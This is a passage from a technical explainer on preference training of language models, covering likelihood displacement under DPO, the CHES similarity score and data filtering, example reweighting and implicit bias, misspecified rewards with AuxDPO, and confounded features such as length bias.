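That depends on how strongly the third answer opposes the preferred one. Suppose the vocabulary also contains a rare token, "Yeah", whose gradient has inner products of −2 with that of "No" and −6 with that of "Never". The change in "Yeah" is $-2r+6$, so it falls only when the ratio $r$ exceeds 3. At those ratios "Never" rises too, so no ratio corrects all the answers at once.

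### The CHES score

Longer responses pass through many hidden embeddings, and Razin and colleagues show that the fall in the preferred response then depends on inner products between all of them. Each inner product has a coefficient that compares the model's prediction errors at the two positions. On average more than 69% of these coefficients were positive across the models and datasets they checked. Setting all of them to one gives the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Write $s^+$ for the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the preferred response's tokens, and $s^-$ for the corresponding sum for the dispreferred response. Then

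$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle s^+,s^-\rangle-\lVert s^+\rVert^2 .$$

The CHES score has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement. If we keep only the gradients for the unembedding matrix and set every coefficient to one, the change in the preferred response's log-probability, $\lVert g^+\rVert^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$, becomes the negative of the CHES score. A high score therefore predicts that the preferred response will become less likely. Computing the score takes one forward pass through the data and no gradients.

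For example, suppose the preferred response has two tokens with hidden embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so $s^+=(2,1)$ and $\lVert s^+\rVert^2=5$. All responses to a prompt share the first embedding, because it depends only on the prompt. The table compares two possible dispreferred responses of three tokens each.

| Dispreferred embeddings | $s^-$ | Inner product | CHES | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
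| $(1,0),(1,1),(1,1)$ | $(3,2)$ | 8 | +3 | +0.08 |
| $(1,0),(0,-1),(0,-1)$ | $(1,-2)$ | 0 | −5 | −1.25 |

The last column uses a variant of the CHES score that replaces each sum with an average. Averaging makes a large difference in the first row, where the dispreferred response has the same embeddings as the preferred one plus an extra token. Without that token, the CHES score would be zero. In practice, nearly all inner products between embeddings are positive, so the unnormalised score partly measures whether the dispreferred response is longer.

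To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback and in AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset. They took groups of 512 pairs from the bottom, the top and three points in between, and trained a separate model with DPO on each group. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Two simpler measures, the number of edits that turn one response into the other and the inner product of the two final hidden embeddings, did not identify the harmful pairs.

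Ranking pairs by difference in length would have been a useful third comparison. One of the lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B had a 508-token preferred response (a recipe for crab bisque) and a 16-token dispreferred response. The results show that the score predicts displacement well, but they don't show how much of its success comes from length.

The CHES score also does not predict which responses gain probability. Razin and colleagues derive a similar formula for how the probability of any unlabelled response changes, but its coefficients can be positive or negative, and they found no general rule for when each occurs. A developer can therefore use CHES to identify pairs that are likely to lower the probability of their preferred response, but not to determine whether the displacement will be catastrophic.

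### A model trained only to refuse

SORRY-Bench is a collection of unsafe prompts for testing whether models refuse them. Razin and colleagues used it to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests, to refuse more often. They kept 435 prompts, used 85% of them for training, and sampled two responses to each prompt from the model being trained. They used a separate judge model to classify each response as a refusal or not, and labelled refusals as preferred over non-refusals. If both or neither of the responses were refusals, they used a reward model to choose the preferred one.

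After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusal rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. The training was not meant to make the models more helpful, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop.

The likely cause is that both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. One prompt was a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both responses declined in almost the same words and offered other help, but after training, Llama wrote the email. As with "No" over "Never", the two refusals differ in tone or detail, and moving the hidden state along that difference may also move it towards complying.

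Razin and colleagues compared three remedies. The first added a supervised term, which raises the within-pair weight on the preferred response. The second used "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, each containing a refusal and a non-refusal written by various models and labelled by people. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The middle columns of the table give the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses.

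| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | large drop |
| DPO with supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | no drop |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | no drop |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | rise, larger than with supervised term |

Filtering gave more refusals than the supervised term, even though the preferred responses still lost a great deal of probability. A loss of 27.7 units makes a particular refusal about a trillion times less likely, but there are many ways to refuse, and other refusals must have gained probability. By the definition above, filtering turned a catastrophic displacement into a benign one. The supervised term protected the exact wording in the training data but improved the behaviour less. The probability of the preferred response is therefore a poor measure of whether a repair has worked.

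### Filtering as a weight of zero

Dropping pairs is a form of reweighting, so reweighting appears to have fixed a failure that came from shared representations, and to have fixed it better than a within-pair correction did.

The filter worked by removing the harmful pairs rather than making them harmless. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have high CHES scores. Mixed pairs, with one of each, had lower scores, and they are the only pairs whose labels favour refusing over complying. Training on a pair of two refusals teaches the model only which refusal the reward model scores higher. Filtering discards that information and leaves the mixed pairs to teach refusal.

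Suppose, using invented numbers, that each two-refusal pair lowers the log-probability of refusing by 3 units and each mixed pair raises it by 2. A batch with seven two-refusal pairs and three mixed pairs then lowers it by 15. Dropping the two-refusal pairs changes the total to +6. Keeping them and giving each mixed pair a weight of 4 changes it to +3, so reweighting can also work without dropping any pairs. Both methods work because the cone of possible steps contains some that raise the log-probability of refusing. If all ten pairs lowered it, the cone would contain no such step.

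The experiment doesn't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of training less, though. The full training set had about 370 pairs, so 5% is about 18. With batches of 32 and one epoch, the filtered run would have made one update, against about 12 for the full data. Razin and colleagues report similar results when keeping up to 15% of the pairs, which would be two updates, and refusal rates that fall as more are kept. Some of the benefit may come from training less, but probably not all of it, because less training alone should leave the refusal rate near its starting value instead of raising it. A run on a random 5% of the pairs would help settle this.

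CHES also scores each pair in isolation, and a filter based only on a pair's own two responses cannot detect effects from other pairs. Razin and colleagues show that training on a pair from one prompt can lower the probability of another prompt's preferred token, even when the labels do not conflict. In their one-token setting, this happens when the two prompts have similar embeddings, neither token in the first prompt's pair is the second prompt's preferred token, and the first pair's preferred token is already more likely than its dispreferred token under the second prompt.

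*DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent selection method that accounts for how pairs relate to one another. It represents each pair by the difference between the average hidden embeddings of its two responses, then chooses pairs whose differences are large and point in directions that the pairs already chosen do not cover. Like a CHES filter, the method tends to skip pairs with near-identical responses, because their differences are small. But it also skips pairs with distinct responses if their differences point in much the same direction as those of pairs already chosen.

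Zhang and colleagues selected 30,000 of 259,000 safety pairs (11.6%) in this way and recovered most of the safety gains of training on all of them. They measured resistance to attacks and general usefulness but did not test whether the method prevents displacement. Their result shows that a developer can give most pairs a weight of zero and keep much of the safety benefit, at least when the dataset is large and repetitive.

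### How far the failure extends

Training on the full dataset made models safer in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the opposite of what happened on SORRY-Bench. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO has often improved models in practice, and they do not claim that catastrophic displacement is universal. Their refusal experiment combined several risk factors: a small dataset, a model that already refused most of the prompts, and the largest learning rate that gave stable training.

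Researchers have also observed displacement in other models and datasets. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) reports an experiment that trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR. Under DPO, 99.99% of the preferred responses that had become less likely after the first epoch became even less likely in the second. With the paper's own loss, SquaredPO, only 10.91% did. Displacement was also less severe with SquaredPO in a small Qwen2 model. These results concern the probability of preferred responses, and the SORRY-Bench experiment showed that this probability can move in the opposite direction from behaviour.

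There is less agreement about where the probability goes. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a single DPO update can move probability to other non-preferred outputs, particularly those that were already likely. Razin and colleagues emphasise how well a token's row aligns with the difference between the labelled tokens' rows. The two accounts are compatible, since alignment determines the relative change in a token's probability, and the same relative change is a larger absolute change when the token starts out likely.

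A single update seems to barely change the probability of responses that share little with the labelled pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested this with an independently written third response that differed in meaning and style from both labelled ones. One update on the pair raised the probability of the preferred response, lowered that of the dispreferred one and had a negligible effect on the third. The paper suggests that spillover between semantically related responses could be a cause of displacement. If so, a developer would need to check responses that share features with the pair, because checking unrelated ones would miss the problem.

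*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) is more cautious about the CHES results than Razin and colleagues are. It says only that similar pairs "might contribute more than others", and notes that the papers blaming similarity measure it in different ways. This caution seems right. CHES separated harmful from harmless groups of pairs very well, but edit distance did not, so the claim that similar responses cause displacement depends on how similarity is measured.

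### When the similar pairs carry the lesson

Filtering is least useful when a correct and an incorrect response differ in a single detail. In mathematics, for example, the most instructive mistake may be a solution that is correct until its last line. Razin and colleagues point out that almost any displacement is catastrophic in such tasks because few responses are correct.

In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a related failure outside DPO, in GRPO. This reinforcement learning method samples several answers to a question, raises the probability of those with above-average rewards and lowers the probability of the rest. When correct answers earn a reward of one and incorrect answers earn zero, GRPO amounts to preference training between the two groups, with weights that depend on the success rate.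 If seven of eight answers are correct, the push against the incorrect answer is seven times as strong as the push towards each correct one.

For each question, Deng and colleagues sampled eight answers, made a single GRPO update, recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct answers, and then reset the model. For some questions the correct answers became only slightly more likely, and for others they became less likely. The incorrect answers to these questions were often nearly right, or had the right result in the wrong format. All the answers came from the current model, so sampling fresh responses does not by itself prevent the problem.

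They criticise filtering for wasting data and for ignoring cases where the correct answer's probability rises too little. Removing the push against incorrect answers altogether often made the correct answers gain several times as much probability, but average test performance fell by 1.3% compared with ordinary GRPO. The model evidently learns something useful from the downward push.

Their alternative, NTHR, weights individual tokens. For each token in an incorrect answer, it adds up the inner products between that token's hidden embedding and those of a correct answer, keeping the coefficients that CHES sets to one. It then reduces the penalty only on the tokens with the largest totals, which often match key reasoning steps in the correct answers. This reduced the problem and improved results on math tests for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters.

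So a similar pair can still be usable if its harmful overlap and its useful contrast lie in different tokens, but if they lie in the same tokens, reducing the penalty also weakens what the model learns from the contrast. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes what may be nearly such a case, in a model that learns to answer questions with a search tool. One correct and one incorrect attempt consisted of tokens with almost identical embeddings. Because GRPO gives each attempt a single reward, penalizing the incorrect one lowered the probability of nearly everything the correct one relied on. If every attempt that could help the model learn the distinction is like this, dropping the similar ones prevents the harm but also removes the useful contrast.

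## What weights change over a whole training run

In a single step, example weights can change the update's direction only within the cone of the pairs' gradients. Over many steps, their influence depends on whether the model can fit the data. If the model is flexible enough to fit every pair, it can reach the same solution under any positive weights, which then affect only the path it takes during training. If the model cannot represent the true preferences, different weights lead to different solutions, but every solution gets some comparisons wrong.

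### Squared loss and the shortest update

IPO's squared loss gives the simplest case. IPO trains the gap between a pair's two log-probabilities to grow by a fixed target $\tau$ relative to the reference model, which is also the starting point here. Suppose the first-order approximation holds for the whole run. The gap for pair $i$ then grows by $\langle d_i,\Delta\theta\rangle$, where $d_i$ is the pair's example gradient and $\Delta\theta$ is the total movement since the start. With weights $w_i$, training minimises

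$$\tfrac12\sum_i w_i\big(\langle d_i,\Delta\theta\rangle-\tau\big)^2,$$

and each step of gradient descent adds $\eta\sum_i w_i\big(\tau-\langle d_i,\Delta\theta\rangle\big)\,d_i$ to $\Delta\theta$.

Every step is a combination of the example gradients, so the total movement is one too, $\Delta\theta=\sum_j a_j d_j$. If training ends with every pair at its target, the coefficients satisfy

$$\sum_j\langle d_i,d_j\rangle\,a_j=\tau\qquad\text{for every pair } i.$$

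For $n$ pairs, these are $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns. If no example gradient is a linear combination of the others, the equations have exactly one solution, and it does not depend on the weights.

This solution is also the shortest update that fits every pair, known as the minimum-norm solution. Any other update that fits every pair differs from it by a vector perpendicular to every $d_i$. That vector is also perpendicular to $\Delta\theta$, so adding it makes the update longer.

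The three-parameter model shows the difference between the path training takes and where it ends. Pair A has the example gradient $(-1,1,1)$ and pair B has $(0,-1,0)$. With a target of 1 for each pair, the equations are $3a_A-a_B=1$ and $-a_A+a_B=1$, which give $a_A=1$, $a_B=2$ and a total update of $(-1,-1,1)$. The table shows the changes in log-probability for pair A's preferred response and the harmful response at a learning rate of 0.02.

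| Weights on A and B | Preferred, first step | Harmful, first step | Preferred, end | Harmful, end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 and 1 | −0.22 | +0.54 | −3 | −3 |
| 1 and 1 | −0.04 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 1 and 10 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −3 | −3 |
| 1 and 0 (B dropped) | −0.02 | +0.06 | −0.33 | +1 |

The weights determine whether the harmful response has risen or fallen after one step, but by the end of training every positive weighting gives the same result, and only dropping a pair changes it. The update $(0,-1,2)$ also fits both pairs and would raise the preferred response by 1. With any positive weights, though, gradient descent reaches $(-1,-1,1)$ instead, because it is shorter.

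This result does not apply to within-pair weights, which let the model move along $g^+$ and $g^-$ separately. That gives $2n$ directions for $n$ targets, so many end points fit the data. When the model is trained on pair A alone until the gap is 1, it lowers the preferred response by 0.33 with equal weights and raises it by 0.64 with weights of 1.25 and 1.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove the general result for linear models. ERM (empirical risk minimisation) is ordinary training with equal weights. Their theorem covers weights that change during training, including schemes that keep raising the weight of the examples with the highest loss. It requires the weights to settle at positive values and the learning rate to be small. To demonstrate this, they trained a linear model on six images of handwritten digits,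 five zeros and a one, with equal weights, with fixed weights that balanced the two classes, and with weights that adapted to the losses. All three runs converged to the same parameters.

The result also holds for very wide neural networks, whose behaviour stays close to the first-order approximation throughout training. A penalty on the distance from the starting point makes the solution depend on the example weights only if it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data. If the training loss still falls below a small number $\epsilon$, the model's outputs differ from those of ordinary training by an amount of order $\sqrt\epsilon$.

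### Logistic loss and the largest margin

DPO's logistic loss has no finite minimum if some update widens the gap for every pair, because a larger update in the same direction always lowers the loss further. Data with this property is called separable. The parameters grow without limit, but their direction can still settle. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that for a linear model it converges to the maximum-margin direction

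$$\hat v=\arg\max_{\lVert v\rVert=1}\ \min_i\ \langle v,d_i\rangle,$$

which makes the smallest gap as large as possible for an update of a given length. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies this to DPO. Under the first-order approximation, DPO is logistic regression on the example gradients, and its update converges to the same kind of direction.

Positive weights do not appear in this formula either. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) briefly explains why for whole-number weights. Giving a pair a weight of 10 is the same as including it ten times, and repeating a pair does not change the smallest gap in the dataset. In the three-parameter example, the maximum-margin direction is again that of $(-1,-1,1)$, so DPO and IPO give the same direction.

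The shape of the loss shows how slowly the weights lose their influence. Once a pair's gap $m$ is large, its DPO loss is close to $e^{-\beta m}$, and multiplying by a weight gives

$$w\,e^{-\beta m}=e^{-\beta\,(m-\ln w/\beta)} .$$

A weight $w$ is therefore equivalent to a fixed offset of $\ln w/\beta$ in the gap, which becomes negligible as the gaps grow. At $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 10 is equivalent to an offset of 23 units of log-probability. In the Gate-DPO experiments, five epochs of plain DPO widened the average gap by only about 14 units, so with gaps of that size at $\beta=0.1$, the weight would keep most of its influence.

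### How long the effect lasts in real networks

Concern that the effect of example weights fades during training predates DPO. Importance weighting is a standard statistical method that weights examples to correct for differences between the mix of training data and the mix the model will be used on. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether this correction works in deep networks that can fit all their training data.

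Their main experiment trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs. The weight ratio between the classes ranged from 256:1 to 1:256, and training ran for 1,000 epochs. Early in training, the network predicted the more heavily weighted class more often. The effect then faded, and by the end the share of test images it classified as dogs had no clear relation to the weights. The pattern also held with the Adam optimiser and when 5% of the training labels were wrong.

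Byrd and Lipton also checked whether the models agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% is slightly inflated because each of those models' predictions was a majority vote over nine runs. Still, changing the weights seems to have affected the labels no more than changing the random starting point did.

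Part of the effect remained with a penalty on large parameters (L2 regularisation) and in a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not preserve it. Byrd and Lipton considered relying on L2 regularisation unsatisfactory in practice, because the strength of the correction then depends on a penalty that developers choose for other reasons.

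Removing examples had a lasting effect. When the training set contained fewer images of one class, the final model favoured the other class, and giving the remaining images extra weight did not restore the balance. The last row of the table above shows the same asymmetry. So does the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, where a filter changed the outcome by dropping most of the pairs.

The result most relevant to language models came from fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases. The effect of the weights faded there too, but more slowly when the weights were more extreme. In those runs the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four.

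*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a theoretical account of the fading. But the theory has gaps. Zhai and colleagues could not extend their logistic result to wide networks without a penalty, because the parameters grow without limit and the first-order approximation eventually fails. They also assume no early stopping, although they cite evidence that weighting often brings little benefit on realistic tasks even when training stops early.

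### Loss functions that keep the effect of weights

Wang and colleagues argue that the problem comes from the exponential tail of the loss and not from the size of the model. They replace it with a tail that falls as a power of the margin, such as $1/m^\alpha$. Gradient descent on a linear model then converges to the direction that minimises

$$\sum_i\frac{w_i}{\langle v,d_i\rangle^{\alpha}}\qquad\text{over unit vectors } v \text{ with every } \langle v,d_i\rangle>0,$$

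which depends on the weights. Under a power law, a weight rescales the margin instead of shifting it, and a rescaling doesn't become negligible as margins grow. For two examples with perpendicular gradients of equal length and $\alpha=1$, a weight of 8 on one gives it twice the margin of the other.

They tested the new loss on imbalanced image data, including a set with ten cats for every dog, and kept training after the networks classified every training image correctly. With weights, the new loss beat the standard loss by up to 9 percentage points in test accuracy. Weights larger than the usual correction worked even better, as their theory predicts. Stopping training early also improved results with the weighted standard loss.

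Changing the tail restores the choice among directions in the cone but adds no new directions. With only pairs A and B, no weights can raise the probability of pair A's preferred response, so a power-law version of DPO would only let a developer choose how much that probability falls relative to the harmful response's.

### What carries over to preference training

Preference training usually stops long before the limit. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) used a typical recipe of one epoch of DPO on 18,013 or 41,238 pairs in batches of 64, which is about 280 or 640 updates. The whole run may therefore fall within the early phase, when weights had a strong effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

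The reference model does not change the limit, although it resembles a penalty for moving too far. It adds a constant to each pair's margin in the DPO loss, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. If training starts from a model other than the reference, these constants differ between pairs. They matter in a short run but eventually become negligible, as the effect of a weight does. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes the reference model as a data weight adjuster because it helps set DPO's scalar $c$ for each pair. The method trains a model once, uses the result as the new reference, then retrains the original model with the weights this reference produces.

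Weights also matter when labels conflict. If raters compare the same two responses four times and split three to one, no model can satisfy all four labels. The DPO loss is lowest at a reward margin of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, in favour of the majority. A weight of 3 on the dissenting label moves the optimal margin to zero, however long training lasts. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives weights that give DPO on noisy labels the same optimum as DPO on clean ones, and trains a small network to approximate them.

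Recent tests on language models suggest that weights affect the result of a training run of ordinary length. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* tested a method that weights human-written responses by how much people preferred them. It compared the real weights with weights shuffled among responses to the same prompt, using ten shuffles in each of four settings. The real weights widened the model's margin between preferred and dispreferred responses more than any of the 40 shuffles did, so it mattered which response received which weight. These weights apply to single responses, though, so the test is weaker evidence about weights on whole pairs.

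In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025), weights on whole sequences worked better than weights on tokens when Gemma 2 2B learned mathematics. With token weights, the model struggled to learn the new task, and its general abilities were preserved about as well or slightly worse. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) computed non-negative weights from the gradients of fine-tuning examples. These weights improved performance when the calculation accounted for the optimiser's rescaling and harmed it when the calculation used raw gradients. Both the improvement and the harm would be surprising if weights had already lost their effect.

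To test directly whether the effect of example weights fades in DPO, one could train copies of one model on the same pairs with different example weights for many epochs, and measure whether the copies' probabilities converge, including those of unlabelled responses. BERT's behaviour suggests that they would, but perhaps only after more training than anyone would want to use.

### When the model cannot represent the preferences

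A language model can fit every pair in its training set and still be unable to represent the preferences behind them. A dataset may have 60,000 pairs and a model may have billions of parameters, but the number of possible prompts and responses is far larger than either. In an April 2025 talk, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan points out that the derivation of DPO assumes a "tabular" model, in which training can adjust the probability of each response to each prompt independently, but in a real model, responses share parameters.

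*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025), the paper behind the talk, describes the consequences geometrically. It treats a reward function as a point in a space with one coordinate for every combination of prompt and response. The implicit rewards that a model with $d$ parameters can express form a surface of at most $d$ dimensions. If the true reward lies off this surface, no setting of the parameters can express it, and the estimation problem is misspecified.

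With unlimited data, DPO finds the point on the surface closest to the true reward by a particular measure of distance. Let $p^*_{a,a'}$ be the true probability that a rater prefers response $a$ to response $a'$, let $p_{a,a'}(r)$ be the probability under an implicit reward $r$, and let $n_{a,a'}$ be the number of comparisons between them. For a single prompt, DPO solves

$$\min_{r\ \text{on the surface}}\ \sum_{a,a'} n_{a,a'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{a,a'}\,\big\|\,p_{a,a'}(r)\big),$$

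where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the true reward is on the surface, the minimum is zero there whatever the counts. Otherwise the counts determine which discrepancies cost most. An example weight multiplies a count, so weights can move the solution along the surface but cannot take it off.

A larger model may not remove the problem. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) separates the limits of the model from structural misspecification, in which the preferences do not have the form that DPO assumes. For example, if most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can reproduce their choices, however large the model is.

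### An example in which the preference order reverses

Gopalan and colleagues construct the smallest possible case, with one prompt, three responses and one parameter $\theta$. The best, middling and worst responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The model gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, and starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely. Raising the shared parameter $\theta$ makes the middling response more likely and the best one less likely.

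The implicit rewards for best, middling and worst are $-\beta\theta$, $\beta\theta$ and 0, up to a shared constant. The model matches the true reward gap at a different value of $\beta\theta$ for each kind of comparison. For middling against worst, the true gap is 1, so the matching value is $\beta\theta=1$. The matching value is −0.5 for best against middling and −2 for best against worst. DPO fits a single compromise value to all three kinds of comparison, and the table shows the result for two sets of counts with $\beta=1$.

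| Comparisons: middling–worst, best–middling, best–worst | $\beta\theta$ | Best | Middling | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 50, 5, 5 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |

When most comparisons are between the middling and worst responses, training reverses the order of the best and middling ones and leaves the model worse than it started. This happens even though the raters' choices are accurate samples of their preferences and the optimisation is exact. Gopalan and colleagues stress that this outcome is more extreme than likelihood displacement. The best response falls while the middling one rises, because other comparisons outweigh those between the two. A single step on one pair cannot cause this.

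Reweighting can fix the reversal. Giving each middling–worst comparison a weight of 0.1 reduces their effective count from 50 to 5, the same as the other pairs, and produces the result in the last row. But in that row, the worst response is more likely than the middling one. The worst response ranks second at every nonzero $\theta$, so every weighting that moves the model gets part of the order wrong.

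A developer cannot tell from the counts alone which error to choose. Equal counts work in the table, but suppose the model starts at $\theta=2$, where the middling response already has a probability of 0.87. With equal counts and $\beta=1$, DPO lowers $\theta$ to about 1.57. Most of the probability that the middling response loses goes to the worst one, and the average reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87. A small step in the other direction would have raised the average reward. To predict which weights would help, a developer would need to know a lot about the true rewards, which the preference data is supposed to reveal.

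### Auxiliary variables

Gopalan and colleagues propose a method, AuxDPO, that aims for the result of two-stage RLHF, the older method with a separate reward model. If that reward model is accurate, training against it can't lower the average reward, even when the language model has few parameters. When $\beta$ is large enough to keep the model near its start, the solution depends on the reward $r$ only through

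$$\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,r(a)\,\nabla\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a),$$

again for a single prompt. Adding any vector $\delta$ to the rewards leaves the solution unchanged if $\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,\delta(a)\,\nabla\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)=0$. Such a vector is a part of the reward that the model cannot act on.

AuxDPO gives each response an auxiliary variable $\delta$, adds the difference $\delta(y^+)-\delta(y^-)$ to the pair's margin in the DPO loss, and trains these variables together with the model under that constraint. In the three-response example, starting from $\theta=0$, the constraint requires the best and middling responses to have equal values of $\delta$. Listed from best to worst, the true rewards split exactly:

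$$(2,1,0)=(0.5,\,-0.5,\,0)+(1.5,\,1.5,\,0).$$

The implicit rewards in the first term correspond to $\beta\theta=-0.5$, and the second term is $\delta$. This fits all three kinds of comparison perfectly, so the counts no longer affect the answer.

In practice, AuxDPO replaces the exact constraint with a penalty estimated from the training responses. Gopalan and colleagues compared it with DPO, IPO and DPOP on three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, which was 25.37% before preference training.

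| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| DPO | 27.06 | 46.60 |
| IPO | 31.73 | 47.17 |
| DPOP | 32.64 | 48.25 |
| AuxDPO | 39.26 | 51.95 |

AuxDPO also did best in most tests that checked only whether a model gave the better of two responses a higher score. When Qwen3-0.6B was trained on UltraFeedback, its accuracy on RewardBench v2 fell by 8% relative to the starting model under DPO and rose by 18% under AuxDPO. In one exception, IPO did better than AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro when Llama-3.2-1B was trained on UltraFeedback.

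The theory may not explain AuxDPO's large gains. The training set has far fewer responses than the model has parameters. If the gradients of those responses are linearly independent, only $\delta = 0$ satisfies the constraint exactly, and AuxDPO becomes plain DPO. Any benefit in a large model would then come from nonzero values of $\delta$, which the penalty discourages but does not rule out. The analysis also assumes a large $\beta$, while DPO runs often use 0.1 or less.

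AuxDPO affects the model's parameters by reweighting examples. It adds auxiliary variables to the margin in each pair's loss, which changes only the scalar in front of $g^+-g^-$. AuxDPO therefore finds weights that move the model towards the RLHF solution without the developer having to know the true rewards. In the three-response example, that solution still ranks the worst response above the middling one. Correcting the order would require a second parameter that moves the worst response separately from the other two.

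## Features that always occur together in the preference data

A model that can represent what raters want may still learn something else, because the data may not show which feature of a response the raters preferred. If every preferred answer is both more accurate and longer than the rejected one, a preference for accuracy and a preference for length explain the labels equally well. Features that vary together like this are called confounded.

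### Four pairs and two features

In this example, a reward model scores a response as $a$ times its accuracy plus $b$ times its length, with both parameters starting at zero. Accuracy and length have separate parameters, so a shared representation cannot cause any failure here. The table shows the preferred response's accuracy and length minus those of the dispreferred response, for two versions of a small dataset.

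| Pair | Lead in accuracy | Lead in length, version 1 | Lead in length, version 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

In version 1, the margin on every pair is $a+b$. Raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same amount leaves every margin unchanged, so any weighted sum of the pairs' losses is unchanged too. No weights can therefore favour accuracy over length. Every pair's gradient is parallel to $(1,1)$, so every weighted step raises $a$ and $b$ equally. When the model later compares a short accurate answer with a long inaccurate one, the margin is $a-b$, which is still zero.

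The model can do worse than chance if length is easier to learn than accuracy. Suppose its length signal is twice as strong, so that every example gradient is $(1,2)$. Comparing the short accurate answer with the long inaccurate one then gives the gradient $(1,-2)$, and each unit of weight on any training pair changes the accurate answer's margin by $1-4=-3$. A held-out test set with the same overlap would not reveal the problem. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes learned rewards that use nuisance variables to predict held-out preferences almost perfectly, but give poor results when a system optimises them.

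Version 2 contains one counterexample, a pair whose preferred response is shorter. The first step is now proportional to

$$(w_1+w_2+w_3+w_4,\;\; w_1+w_2+w_3-w_4).$$

Equal weights give $(4,2)$. A weight of 3 on pair 4 gives $(6,0)$, which rewards accuracy and leaves length alone. A weight of 5 gives $(8,-2)$, and the model starts to prefer short answers. (A run long enough to give every pair a margin of exactly 1 would end at $a=1$ and $b=0$ under any positive weights.)

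When counterexamples are rare, upweighting them makes training noisier. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 pairs are like pair 1 and ten are like pair 4. Balancing the two groups takes a weight of 99 on each of the ten. The noise in a weighted average depends on the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1980^2}{990+10\times 99^2}\approx 40,$$

so the weighted dataset is about as noisy as one of 40 equally weighted pairs. One wrong label among the ten also counts as much as 99 wrong labels among the others.

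It therefore matters whether the data cover the combinations that tell the features apart. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) discusses a similar condition, latent overlap, and notes that it is hard to control in practice. Length is one of the easier features to check. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) splits each dataset by whether the preferred response is the longer one and takes a balanced sample from the two parts, which works as long as neither part is empty.

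### Length bias

Real preference data usually contain many pairs in which the shorter response wins. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) studies MultiPref, a dataset with 30,847 judgments by 227 annotators. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99), so the shorter one still won more than a quarter of these comparisons. DPO on this data increased the average answer length from 289 to 385 tokens for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and from 310 to 378 for one with 8 billion.

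Their method, BA-DPO, adds a bias term to the margin in the DPO loss. Let $u$ be the margin and $\theta$ the estimated bias towards length. The scalar in front of $g^+-g^-$ changes from $\sigma(-u)$ to

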